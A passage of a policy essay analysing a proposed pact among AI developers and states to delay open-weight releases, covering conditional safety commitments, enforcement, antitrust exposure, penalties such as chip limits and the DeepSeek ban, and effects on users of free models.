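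No state has a veto, since any states that together hold 48 votes could complete the total. This suits an election better than a pact on weights, which may depend on a single developer. The compact's timing rule, which the Paris Agreement lacks, is more useful for such a pact. The compact governs an election only if its members hold at least 270 votes on July 20 of that year, so if some members left and the total fell below that, the rest would go back to the old system for that election.

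### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's safety policy requires the company to have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with dangerous abilities, but includes a condition under which it can loosen that requirement. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

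Fortune (2025) reports that critics singled out this clause. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, so under it one strong open release might allow OpenAI to weaken the protections on its closed models.

Anthropic made the opposite change, from an unconditional promise to a conditional one. PC Gamer quotes the original policy, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Anthropic dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic still recommends strict measures for the whole industry but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

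An appendix describes when Anthropic promises to delay a model that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. If just one competitor adopts a better precaution that would be no more costly for Anthropic, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay. It may also pause in other circumstances.

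Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether these conditions hold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so could have forced it into costly safeguards or even a pause. A pledge on weights would create the same incentive if each developer assessed its own models.

A condition can also make a promise meaningless. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, describes an offer Anthropic made in June 2026 to slow down only if every rival did the same. The blogger calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." A developer can answer this objection by limiting its condition to the rivals whose actions would affect the result.

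In September, OpenAI matched an unconditional promise by Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same sort of access as employees, and announced that "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do so too, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Two months later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that evaluators had started work at Anthropic. But Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that neither company has given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property.

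A company that works with evaluators gives up some secrecy and takes on some trouble but loses few customers, so OpenAI had little to gain by letting Anthropic go first. It would give up more by withholding weights. Anthropic seems to make the same distinction in its own promises. By itself, it will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making the next one more capable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). But it wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

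### Starting restraint and ending it

A condition that starts restraint protects a developer from being the first to withhold its weights. A condition that ends restraint protects it from being the last. The existing promises combine the two in different ways:

| Promise | When restraint starts | When it ends | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's safeguards | Already in force | OpenAI may loosen it if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI |
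| Anthropic's delay when ahead | No competitor will soon have a comparable model | Anthropic can show its model is safe, or loses its lead | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's delay when rivals are careful | All competitors with such models can show they are safe | Anthropic's precautions match theirs | Anthropic |
| Popular vote compact | Members hold 270 votes | Members hold fewer than 270 on July 20 of an election year | Anyone can count |

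Developers need both kinds of condition, but a carelessly written ending condition makes a pact very fragile. Suppose any release by an outsider frees every member to publish what it likes. If ten outsiders each have a 5 per cent chance of releasing a strong model in a given year and decide independently, the pact has a 40 per cent chance of ending that year. A member that regretted signing could also secretly give its weights to an outsider, wait for the outsider to publish them, and then claim to be free of the pact.

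### A model pledge

The pledge below is for the state in the earlier examples. Access is worth 10 units to that state for each month of lag, and the limits cost it 60 units. It only breaks even at a lag of six months, so the pledge's target is seven months.

1. Each signatory keeps a model's weights private until seven months after member states receive an equally good closed model. It may publish sooner if an equally good model is already free to download. It never publishes a model that fails the agreed danger tests.
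2. These duties begin once every developer with a model less than seven months behind the closed frontier has signed, whether or not it has published that model. The member states' limits begin once the best free model is at least seven months behind.
3. A testing body, which the signatories and member states appoint together, decides whether these conditions hold. It checks every three months, and within seven days of any developer announcing a strong model. Signatories show it their unreleased models from the day they sign.
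4. Any developer may join later on the same terms.
5. If an outsider publishes a model less than seven months behind, it has 90 days to join. If it doesn't, the signatories' duties and the states' limits stop until both starting conditions hold again. The ban on models that fail the danger tests continues.
6. Each signatory leaves a deposit with a neutral bank. It loses the deposit if it breaks these terms, or if a company it controls or anyone to whom it gave weights does so.
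7. Signatures lapse if the duties haven't begun within a year. Once the duties begin, they last two years, and signatories decide six months before the end whether to renew.

The first clause combines the delay line, the danger line and the rule on matching free models described earlier, so developers further behind can keep publishing. "Equally good" still applies to each important use separately.

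The trigger is the residual lag because a headcount could be met without the strongest developer and a list of names goes out of date. In the counting example, the models of developers A to F trail by 2, 4, 5, 7, 7 and 12 months. The lag rule requires A, B and C to join today, and would require whoever replaced them. Its weakness is that developers outside the pledge don't have to show the testing body anything. Testers can buy access to a model that an outsider sells through an API, but they can only guess how capable an in-house model is.

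The pledge is deliberately harder to start than to keep going. An outsider's unpublished model can stop the duties from beginning, but once they have begun, only a release can end them. Otherwise the duties might switch on and off each time a company announced a model.

The testing body would need both Chinese and American members, since developers in either country probably wouldn't accept a judgment made only by the other. If its members can't agree that the condition holds, the duties shouldn't begin. Seven days is very little time for a review, but a two-week review would have finished after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights.

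Offering newcomers the same terms removes one reason to hold out for a better deal. The deposit partly replaces enforcement by a court. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer got 4 by keeping its promise and 6 by breaking it, so losing a deposit worth more than 2 would deter it. The deposit matters most near the end of the two years, when the threat of retaliation in later rounds is much weaker.

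The one-year limit stops an old signature from binding a company whose circumstances have since changed. States have been joining the popular vote compact for 19 years, but a developer's position can change completely within a year.

### Three cases

Suppose each developer stays the same number of months behind the frontier, and A's best model is already public when the pledge opens for signature. The table shows how many months the best free model trails the closed frontier in each case. In the last two columns, a newcomer called G waits a year and then publishes a model one month behind the frontier.

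| Months after A, B and C sign (or A refuses) | A, B and C sign | A refuses | G publishes, then joins | G publishes and stays out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 12 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 18 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

If A, B and C all sign, their duties begin at once, but A's existing model is still freely available. After five months, that model will be seven months behind and the states' limits will begin. Access is then worth 70 against a cost of 60. D and E never have to sign, because their models are already seven months behind. The developers bear all the cost for the first five months, so the states should sign on the same day as the developers, with limits that start automatically. If the states could wait, they might ask for better terms in the fifth month.

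If A refuses, the duties never begin. B and C can go on publishing, and their signatures lapse after a year. The states' limits never begin either, so the states don't pay 60 for access worth 20.

If C is the developer that stays out, the lag could reach five months, which makes access worth 50. The full pledge still wouldn't start, but the parties could attach a lighter version in advance, with a five-month delay for developers and limits that cost the states 40. A and B would be enough to start it, and the states would come out 10 ahead. Agreeing on this version beforehand avoids a new negotiation after C refuses, but it may also tempt C to refuse, since the others would go ahead without it.

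G's release after a year immediately cuts the value of access from 70 to 10. A, B and C may respond by publishing their own best models straight away, which would draw some attention away from G but wouldn't shorten the lag any further, because those models are all weaker than G's. If G joins three months after the release and publishes nothing better in the meantime, its model is four months behind when it joins, and the lag is back to seven months by month 18. For most of those six months, the states are paying more for access than it is worth.

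If G stays out and keeps publishing models one month behind the frontier, the duties and limits stop at month 15. The states will have had the lag they wanted for seven of those 15 months. Whether signing is worth it depends on how easily they can undo what they gave up. A state can lift a ceiling on model size in a day, but it can't take back what inspectors learned in its data centres.

### What outsiders can check

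Outsiders can check whether a company has published a model's weights much more easily than whether it has delayed training a model. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the new one. But if a signatory publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, so the bank holding its deposit can act on public evidence.

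Signatories could still try to publish weights without appearing to, for example by requiring a licence that anyone can get by filling in a form. A pledge that defined open release by the type of licence would miss many releases, since many developers write their own licences. According to the Manhattan Institute, only 29 per cent of American open-weight models with more than 20 billion parameters use the standard Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, compared with 81 per cent of Chinese ones. A better definition would count weights as published if their developer gives them to anyone who isn't on the testing body's list and hasn't promised to keep them private. It should also cover a file of changes that turns a free model into a withheld one.

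Private transfers are harder to catch. A developer could give its weights to a partner company or a friendly government, and nobody else would know until that recipient published them. The developer can make a slightly different copy for each recipient, so that testers can trace a published copy to the recipient it came from. This helps only if the developer wants to find that recipient, or has to register each copy with the testing body before sharing it.

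If A's weights appear on an anonymous website, A will say they were stolen, and the testing body may be unable to prove otherwise. Taking the deposit anyway would give A a strong reason to guard its weights, but a careful company might refuse to sign if it could lose its deposit because a foreign spy stole its weights. Signatories could agree to take half the deposit if A had met an agreed security standard before the leak, and all of it otherwise. The states would have lost their lag whoever was to blame, so the 90-day period should also apply after a leak.

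The testing body also has to see signatories' unreleased models, and the dispute over employee-like access suggests this will be difficult. But its members only need to run an agreed set of tests on each model and report how many months it trails the frontier, which reveals much less than details of how the developer trained it.

### A pact or a cartel?

Competitors who agree to keep a product off the market may be breaking American law, even if they have a good reason. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, courts treat price-fixing and plain agreements to restrict output as illegal in themselves, but when a restriction forms part of a legitimate collaboration, they weigh its benefits to competition against the harm.

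The law firm thinks a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement to slow AI development if a court classes it as a plain restriction on output. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

A pact to withhold weights would be at least as exposed to antitrust claims. Free models hold down the price of closed ones, so customers could argue that the pact made them pay more. Their argument would be stronger if closed developers paid open ones not to publish. Companies might not protect themselves by avoiding a joint document, because a court can infer an agreement when they exchange conditional promises in public and then act on them. The delay would be harder to defend than the ban on dangerous models, because it is meant to keep free models worse than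 the ones states get through the bargain.

The September promises on evaluators are much safer. Each company can let evaluators in without coordinating with the others, as Holland & Knight notes, and neither company promised to sell less.

AI companies asked for antitrust protection in 2026. Amodei called for a narrow waiver to let developers coordinate on safety (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*). AI companies also sought a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver for the safety work his company was discussing with Anthropic and Google (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, suspected the companies of wanting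 protection from challengers.

None of the main proposals would clearly cover a pact on weights:

| Proposal or existing route | What it would protect | Would it cover withholding weights? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banks-Schiff bill | Sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and data theft by Chinese companies | No, it covers only information |
| Manhattan Institute's safe harbour | Security cooperation among companies that regularly publish weights | No, it requires publication |
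| Safe harbour below a 25 per cent market share | Joint research and development | Unlikely, since the pact needs all the leaders |
| Guidance like the 2014 statement on cybersecurity | Sharing technical information about threats | Probably not |
| Justice Department business review | A specific plan that companies submit in advance | Only if officials approve it |

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff's bill may have the best chance, because its supporters have folded it into the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* attributes the market-share proposal to the research group ICLE. Chinese models alone accounted for 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, so a pact that included their developers could easily exceed 25 per cent.

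Companies can request a business review now. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, promising that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". But it also warns that the 2014 guidance doesn't necessarily settle questions about when companies release products. Officials could approve the danger tests and advance notice of releases more easily than the seven-month delay.

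Governments could avoid much of the problem by making the pledge to one another. Each would sign in place of its developers and order them to withhold their weights, using the same trigger, testing body and expiry date. A company that obeys such an order hasn't conspired with anyone. American courts have also shown some deference to foreign orders. In 2021 a federal appeals court dismissed a price-fixing case against Chinese vitamin C exporters because Chinese law had required them to coordinate. The governments would no longer need the deposit, since they could fine a company or refuse it a licence. An American order would need authority from Congress, which could settle the antitrust question in the same law.

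## What can be done about developers who stay out?

A participation condition protects developers who sign, but it doesn't reward them for signing. Governments could reward an uncommitted developer for joining or penalize it for staying out. Offering computing power looks more promising than banning a developer's models, because a ban leaves the weights on the internet. If outside developers still don't join, an access bargain can still offer states benefits that can't be downloaded.

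### Refrigerators and tariffs

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer penalized countries that stayed out by restricting their trade with members. As first adopted, UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could not export the chemicals to non-members. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing them from non-members.

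Each new member therefore took another market away from the countries that stayed out. Suppose a non-member earns 1 unit from selling refrigerators to each of ten countries, and joining would cost it 4. It stays out when three of the ten have joined, because it loses only 3, but once the fifth joins it loses 5 and is better off joining too. With open weights, each developer that withholds instead makes staying out more attractive, because it leaves more users for those who still publish.

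In 1990, the treaty's members also created a fund to pay the extra costs developing countries would face in giving up the chemicals. They budgeted $160 million for the first three years and promised $80 million more if China and India joined, which both soon did.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar penalty in climate policy. Members of his "climate club" would agree on a carbon price and charge a tariff on imports from everyone else. He blamed the Kyoto Protocol's failure on free-riding and noted in a lecture that "there were no penalties for dropping out" (IIASA, *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties*, 2014). *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) found in simulations that without penalties, the only stable groups of countries cut emissions very little, while small trade penalties could keep a large group stable and cut emissions a lot.

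A small tariff can be enough because it applies to all of an outsider's exports, including those unrelated to carbon. A country that sells $200 billion of goods a year to club members would lose $3 billion a year to a 1.5 per cent tariff if its exporters bore the whole cost. It should join if joining costs less than that.

Both schemes rely on customs officers, who can stop a refrigerator at a port. Inspection had limits even under the ozone treaty. UNEP lists a decision on whether members could restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. These might include a circuit board that a factory had cleaned with the chemicals, which an officer couldn't identify by looking at it. Model weights are even harder to stop because they can cross a border without passing through a port, and a tariff on a free download would raise no money.

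Governments that want to influence an AI developer therefore have to act on something other than the weights. They have five main options:

| Instrument | Whom it reaches | Cost to those who use it | Effect on the residual lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to closed models | The developer's home government | More openings for distillation | Longer only if that government restrains its developers |
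| Money or computing power | Developers that publish for commercial reasons | Payments for each new generation of models | Longer if every developer within the required lag accepts |
| Limits on chips and cloud services | Developers that need foreign hardware | Lost sales and possible retaliation | May delay the next model, but not those already public |
| Refusal to host | Customers who don't run models themselves | Business lost to other hosts | None if anyone else offers the model |
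| Bans on use | Users whom the government controls | Replacing the model, often with a dearer one | None unless the lost users change the developer's mind |

### Paying a developer not to publish

Access to closed models is the easiest reward to offer, but it appeals least to the governments whose developers most need to join. At the end of July 2026, China's government could already use Kimi K3, which was 1.7 months behind the closed frontier. If the government valued each month of lead at 10 units, access to the best American model would have been worth 17 units to it. A government whose developers trailed by a year would have valued access more, but those developers weren't shortening the lag between open and closed models.

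Developers can be paid directly to withhold their weights. The payment has to replace only the income that depends on publishing, which is hard for an outsider to estimate. According to Sharma, Moonshot's revenue from selling access to its models has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3. Some customers probably came because the weights were free, but others would have paid for a good model anyway. K3's licence also requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Alibaba uses its free Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud service, so it might want compensation for lost cloud sales too.

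In the model pledge, developers A, B and C have models that trail by 2, 4 and 5 months. If all three join, each member state gets access worth 70 units and gives up 60 by accepting limits, for a gain of 10. If A won't join for less than 150 units, at least 15 states have to contribute, and with only 15 each gives up its whole gain. The states can prevent free-riding among themselves by charging the contribution as a fee for access. But if B and C see A's payment and demand the same, the total rises to 450 units and at least 45 states have to contribute.

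A payment also rewards companies for threatening to release weights. Developer D, seven months behind, might hurry to build a stronger model just to be paid to keep it private. The ozone fund avoided the worst of this by paying agreed extra costs instead of whatever a country asked for. States could set a fixed total in advance and divide it among all developers that withhold strong models. A newcomer would then reduce the other developers' shares without costing the states more. With too many newcomers, though, the shares might become too small to persuade anyone. The comparison with the ozone fund is also limited, because a chemical factory needs converting only once, whereas a developer gives up something with every new model it withholds.

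Computing power may be a better reward than money. One reason for Chinese developers to publish weights is that they lack the chips to serve many customers themselves. A company with enough capacity could sell access to its model and keep the weights private. But it could also use the same chips to train a stronger model and then leave the pact. Members could reduce this risk by renting the company capacity in data centres they control, and ending the rental if it published the weights.

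### Taking chips away

Chips are physical goods, so they are the closest AI equivalent of a controlled chemical. After Moonshot announced K3, the Trump administration reportedly considered putting the company on the Entity List, which would have placed licence restrictions on its supplies of American technology. The US Commerce Department had already said in January 2026 that it would review licence applications for certain advanced chips case by case, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state-run newspaper. The department could grant these licences on the condition that the buyer does not publish models above an agreed threshold.

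Such a condition would be hard to enforce once the chips had arrived. A cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, so renting capacity gives more lasting influence than selling hardware.

Chip limits have had mixed effects so far. Meinhardt and colleagues observe that the chip shortage pushed Chinese developers towards designs that need less computing power. Chinese hardware is also becoming a better substitute. Sharma reports that eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on their products the day it was released in the spring of 2026. Every model that runs well on Chinese chips weakens an American threat to withhold chips.

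Chip restrictions could also backfire, because a developer with too few chips to serve its own customers has more reason to release its model's weights and let others run it. The restrictions would then slow the developer's next model but make it more likely to release that model openly. The delay might still lengthen the lag, but a government would probably get more restraint by offering chips on the condition that the developer withholds its weights than by refusing them outright.

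### Refusing to host

Hosting companies store weights for people to download and run models for paying customers. Refusing to store weights achieves little. Mistral released its first model in 2023 through a file-sharing network, which needs no central website, and Chinese sites can host weights that American sites remove.

If cloud companies refuse to run a model, customers who don't own suitable machines are affected more than those who do. Microsoft has offered DeepSeek's R1 on its cloud service, and Amazon began offering Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in October 2026, according to Global Times. The Trump administration reportedly considered an executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order might have persuaded both companies to stop.

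If large hosts refused to run K3, Moonshot would lose income it might have earned under the model's licence. Z.ai would lose less from a boycott of GLM-5.2, because its MIT licence lets hosts run the model without paying. Either way, a government deciding whether to join an access bargain could still run the weights itself or use a host elsewhere. The lag would stay the same until the developer withheld its next model because of the lost business.

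### The order against DeepSeek

On October 20, 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security published a notice ordering civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they had. The order had taken effect on July 24. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) quotes the notice as also requiring agencies to remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Contractors who find such products in their government work must report them within three business days.

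An agency therefore can't avoid the order by buying from an American company that builds on DeepSeek's weights. The order may even cover goods that were made with DeepSeek but don't contain it, which could be as hard to recognise as the similar case of circuit boards in the ozone treaty. Separate orders apply to the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes the civilian order as broader because it includes products that others developed with DeepSeek.

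The order responded to data and security concerns and was not an attempt to make DeepSeek withhold its weights. According to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, the department's main concerns were that DeepSeek stores users' data in China, sends their prompts to servers there, and has security flaws. An agency that runs the weights on its own machines avoids the first two problems. The department also warned that the models themselves might contain malware, according to The Standard's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026).

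DeepSeek gains nothing under this order by withholding its weights. If it stopped publishing them and served its models only from China, the department would worry more about data. A ban could induce a developer to join a pact only if joining ended the ban.

The order also missed Moonshot, the developer that set the lag at the end of July. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* reports that DeepSeek is the only Chinese AI company the order names. The lag would still have been 1.7 months if every copy of DeepSeek's models had been deleted.

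A broader ban could reduce what a developer gains by publishing. In an earlier example, a developer gained 8 units by publishing alone and 6.5 by joining the pact. Joining would become the better choice only if a ban took away more than 1.5 units, almost a fifth of the gain from publishing. Civilian agencies in one country probably aren't worth that much to a company with users all over the world. Belgium, Italy and Taiwan have also banned officials from using DeepSeek, while Canada, India and others restrict it, according to Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026). Most users, however, work for businesses or themselves. The American order still lets them use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

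A ban that persuaded DeepSeek to withhold its next model would still leave copies of its last one in circulation. If 1,000 organisations had copied a model and a ban made 400 of them delete it, the other 600 would still have working copies, and any of them could pass one to a state that wanted it.

Banning members of an access bargain from using outsiders' models would not help either. Members would have to give up the free models as well as accept the bargain's other limits, while non-members could keep using the models and accept no limits. The ban would make joining less attractive without making non-members any worse off.

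A wider ban would be difficult to impose in the United States. Sharma doubts that a general ban on downloads would be lawful, and points out that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchases. Removing technology can also cost far more than expected. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to take Chinese equipment out of rural phone networks, but approved costs reached $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years. Replacing a model is much easier than replacing network equipment, at least until an organisation has built many of its own tools around the model.

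### Retaliation

China could answer any of these penalties with its own. It controls much of the world's rare earth supply and has threatened trade retaliation over the distillation accusations. The US seems to take the risk seriously. In June 2026, it delayed blacklisting DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms to avoid raising tensions with China, according to unnamed sources in Newsquawk's *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (2026).

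A refusal to cooperate would be the most damaging retaliation against a pact on open weights. Beijing's signature could bind every Chinese developer, and losing it would outweigh the benefit of taking a few customers away from DeepSeek.

A penalty is less provocative if many countries adopt it together, announce it in advance and apply the same test to American and Chinese companies. It should also exempt any developer that withholds its strongest models, even one that refuses to sign anything. The ozone treaty had a similar exemption, which let members trade with a country that hadn't joined if it showed that it obeyed the same limits. These precautions make retaliation less likely but can't rule it out, which is one more reason to try rewards first.

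### Users who depend on free models

Penalties that succeed in making developers withhold their weights could hurt people who had no part in the dispute. Meinhardt and colleagues note that for users with few resources, the practical advantages of open models can matter more than a small gain in performance. Price is one of those advantages, even for users who pay a host to run the model. In autumn 2026, DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Global Times. Lilan Dayananda, a Sri Lankan entrepreneur, told the newspaper that competition between China and the United States was important for preventing monopolies.

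A pact that uses the delay line does less harm than this suggests, because strong free models would arrive only a few months late. The delay would matter little to a school that is happy with last year's free model, but it might matter a lot to a start-up competing with richer foreign companies, and the start-up's government may not have signed the access bargain. The fairest remedy is to offer access to small users in poorer countries whether or not their governments join. That would weaken those governments' reason to join, so the offer would have to be limited, for example to schools, clinics and very small firms.

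Sharma questions how much independence open weights give a country. In 2025, Malaysia launched a self-described sovereign AI that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Her larger concern is that countries come to depend on the next release, which the developer may decide not to publish. This is a good argument against relying on a single supplier, but it doesn't make a closed model safer to depend on. A country that has downloaded weights can at least keep using them if the supplier stops releasing new ones.

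### Protecting the market leaders

Closed developers would gain from almost every measure in this section. Chip limits slow their rivals, refusing to host open models removes cheaper competitors from the platforms where customers look, and banning the use of those models sends buyers back to closed developers. Critics can reasonably suspect that a company calling for such measures cares more about its market than about the access bargain.

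A penalty serves the pact if it ends when the outsider agrees to withhold its weights and the outsider can then sell its model in competition with the others. If the penalty continues, it protects incumbents or has some other purpose, as the DeepSeek order does. Governments should therefore choose the penalties and let an independent body decide when they end. Closed developers could also pay into the fund that compensates open ones, provided governments collect the money and decide how to spend it. A direct payment from one company to another would invite the antitrust claims described earlier.

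Even with these precautions, customers would have fewer good free models, and closed developers could probably charge more. States could partly address this by setting the price of access in the bargain.

### What nobody can download

If a strong outsider can't be moved, states can stop relying on withheld weights and offer something else. Let *S* be what a state gains each year from everything in the agreement other than access to a closed model. It has a reason to join when

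*S* + *v(t)* − *v(t − L)* > *C*

where *C* is the cost of the limits. With a lag of 1.7 months and access worth 10 units a month, a state facing limits that cost 60 needs *S* to be more than 43. If a free model catches up completely, it needs more than 60.

Computing power is the most obvious thing to offer. A compressed copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro needs 18 processors, so a state given 180 could run ten copies. Each new free model makes those processors more useful, so computing power becomes a more attractive offer even when the release makes access to closed models less attractive.

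Members could also cut off part of this benefit if a state broke the rules. For example, they could supply capacity year by year and stop if inspectors found a hidden data centre. A government that fears being cut off for unrelated reasons might insist on having the machines on its own territory. But it would still need spare parts, newer chips and people who know how to run the system, so the suppliers would keep some influence.

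Technical support would include training engineers, adapting models to local languages and keeping systems secure. China already competes to provide such support. Sharma reports that Huawei has opened a cloud centre in Egypt alongside an Arabic language model, and has promised to train 300,000 people in Pakistan and 150,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. A state can therefore compare the support it is offered with what China would give it without inspections, and only the difference counts towards *S*. But China has to pay for each data centre and training course, whereas one free release serves every country at almost no extra cost.

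States can use rival offers to get better terms. In 2006, the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in credit to build a national phone network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia became so dependent on ZTE that it divided the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover its bargaining power. A state that took computing power under an AI agreement might likewise want at least two members to supply it.

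The computing power that members hand out could train dangerous models, so it should go only to data centres that inspectors can visit. This kind of bargain also leaves the outsider's model on the internet, where criminals can use it. Members could respond with another service, in which a closed developer searches a country's power grid and hospital software for flaws and supplies the repairs. Closed models were still well ahead at hacking in November 2026, and a free model can't replace the people who install the repairs.
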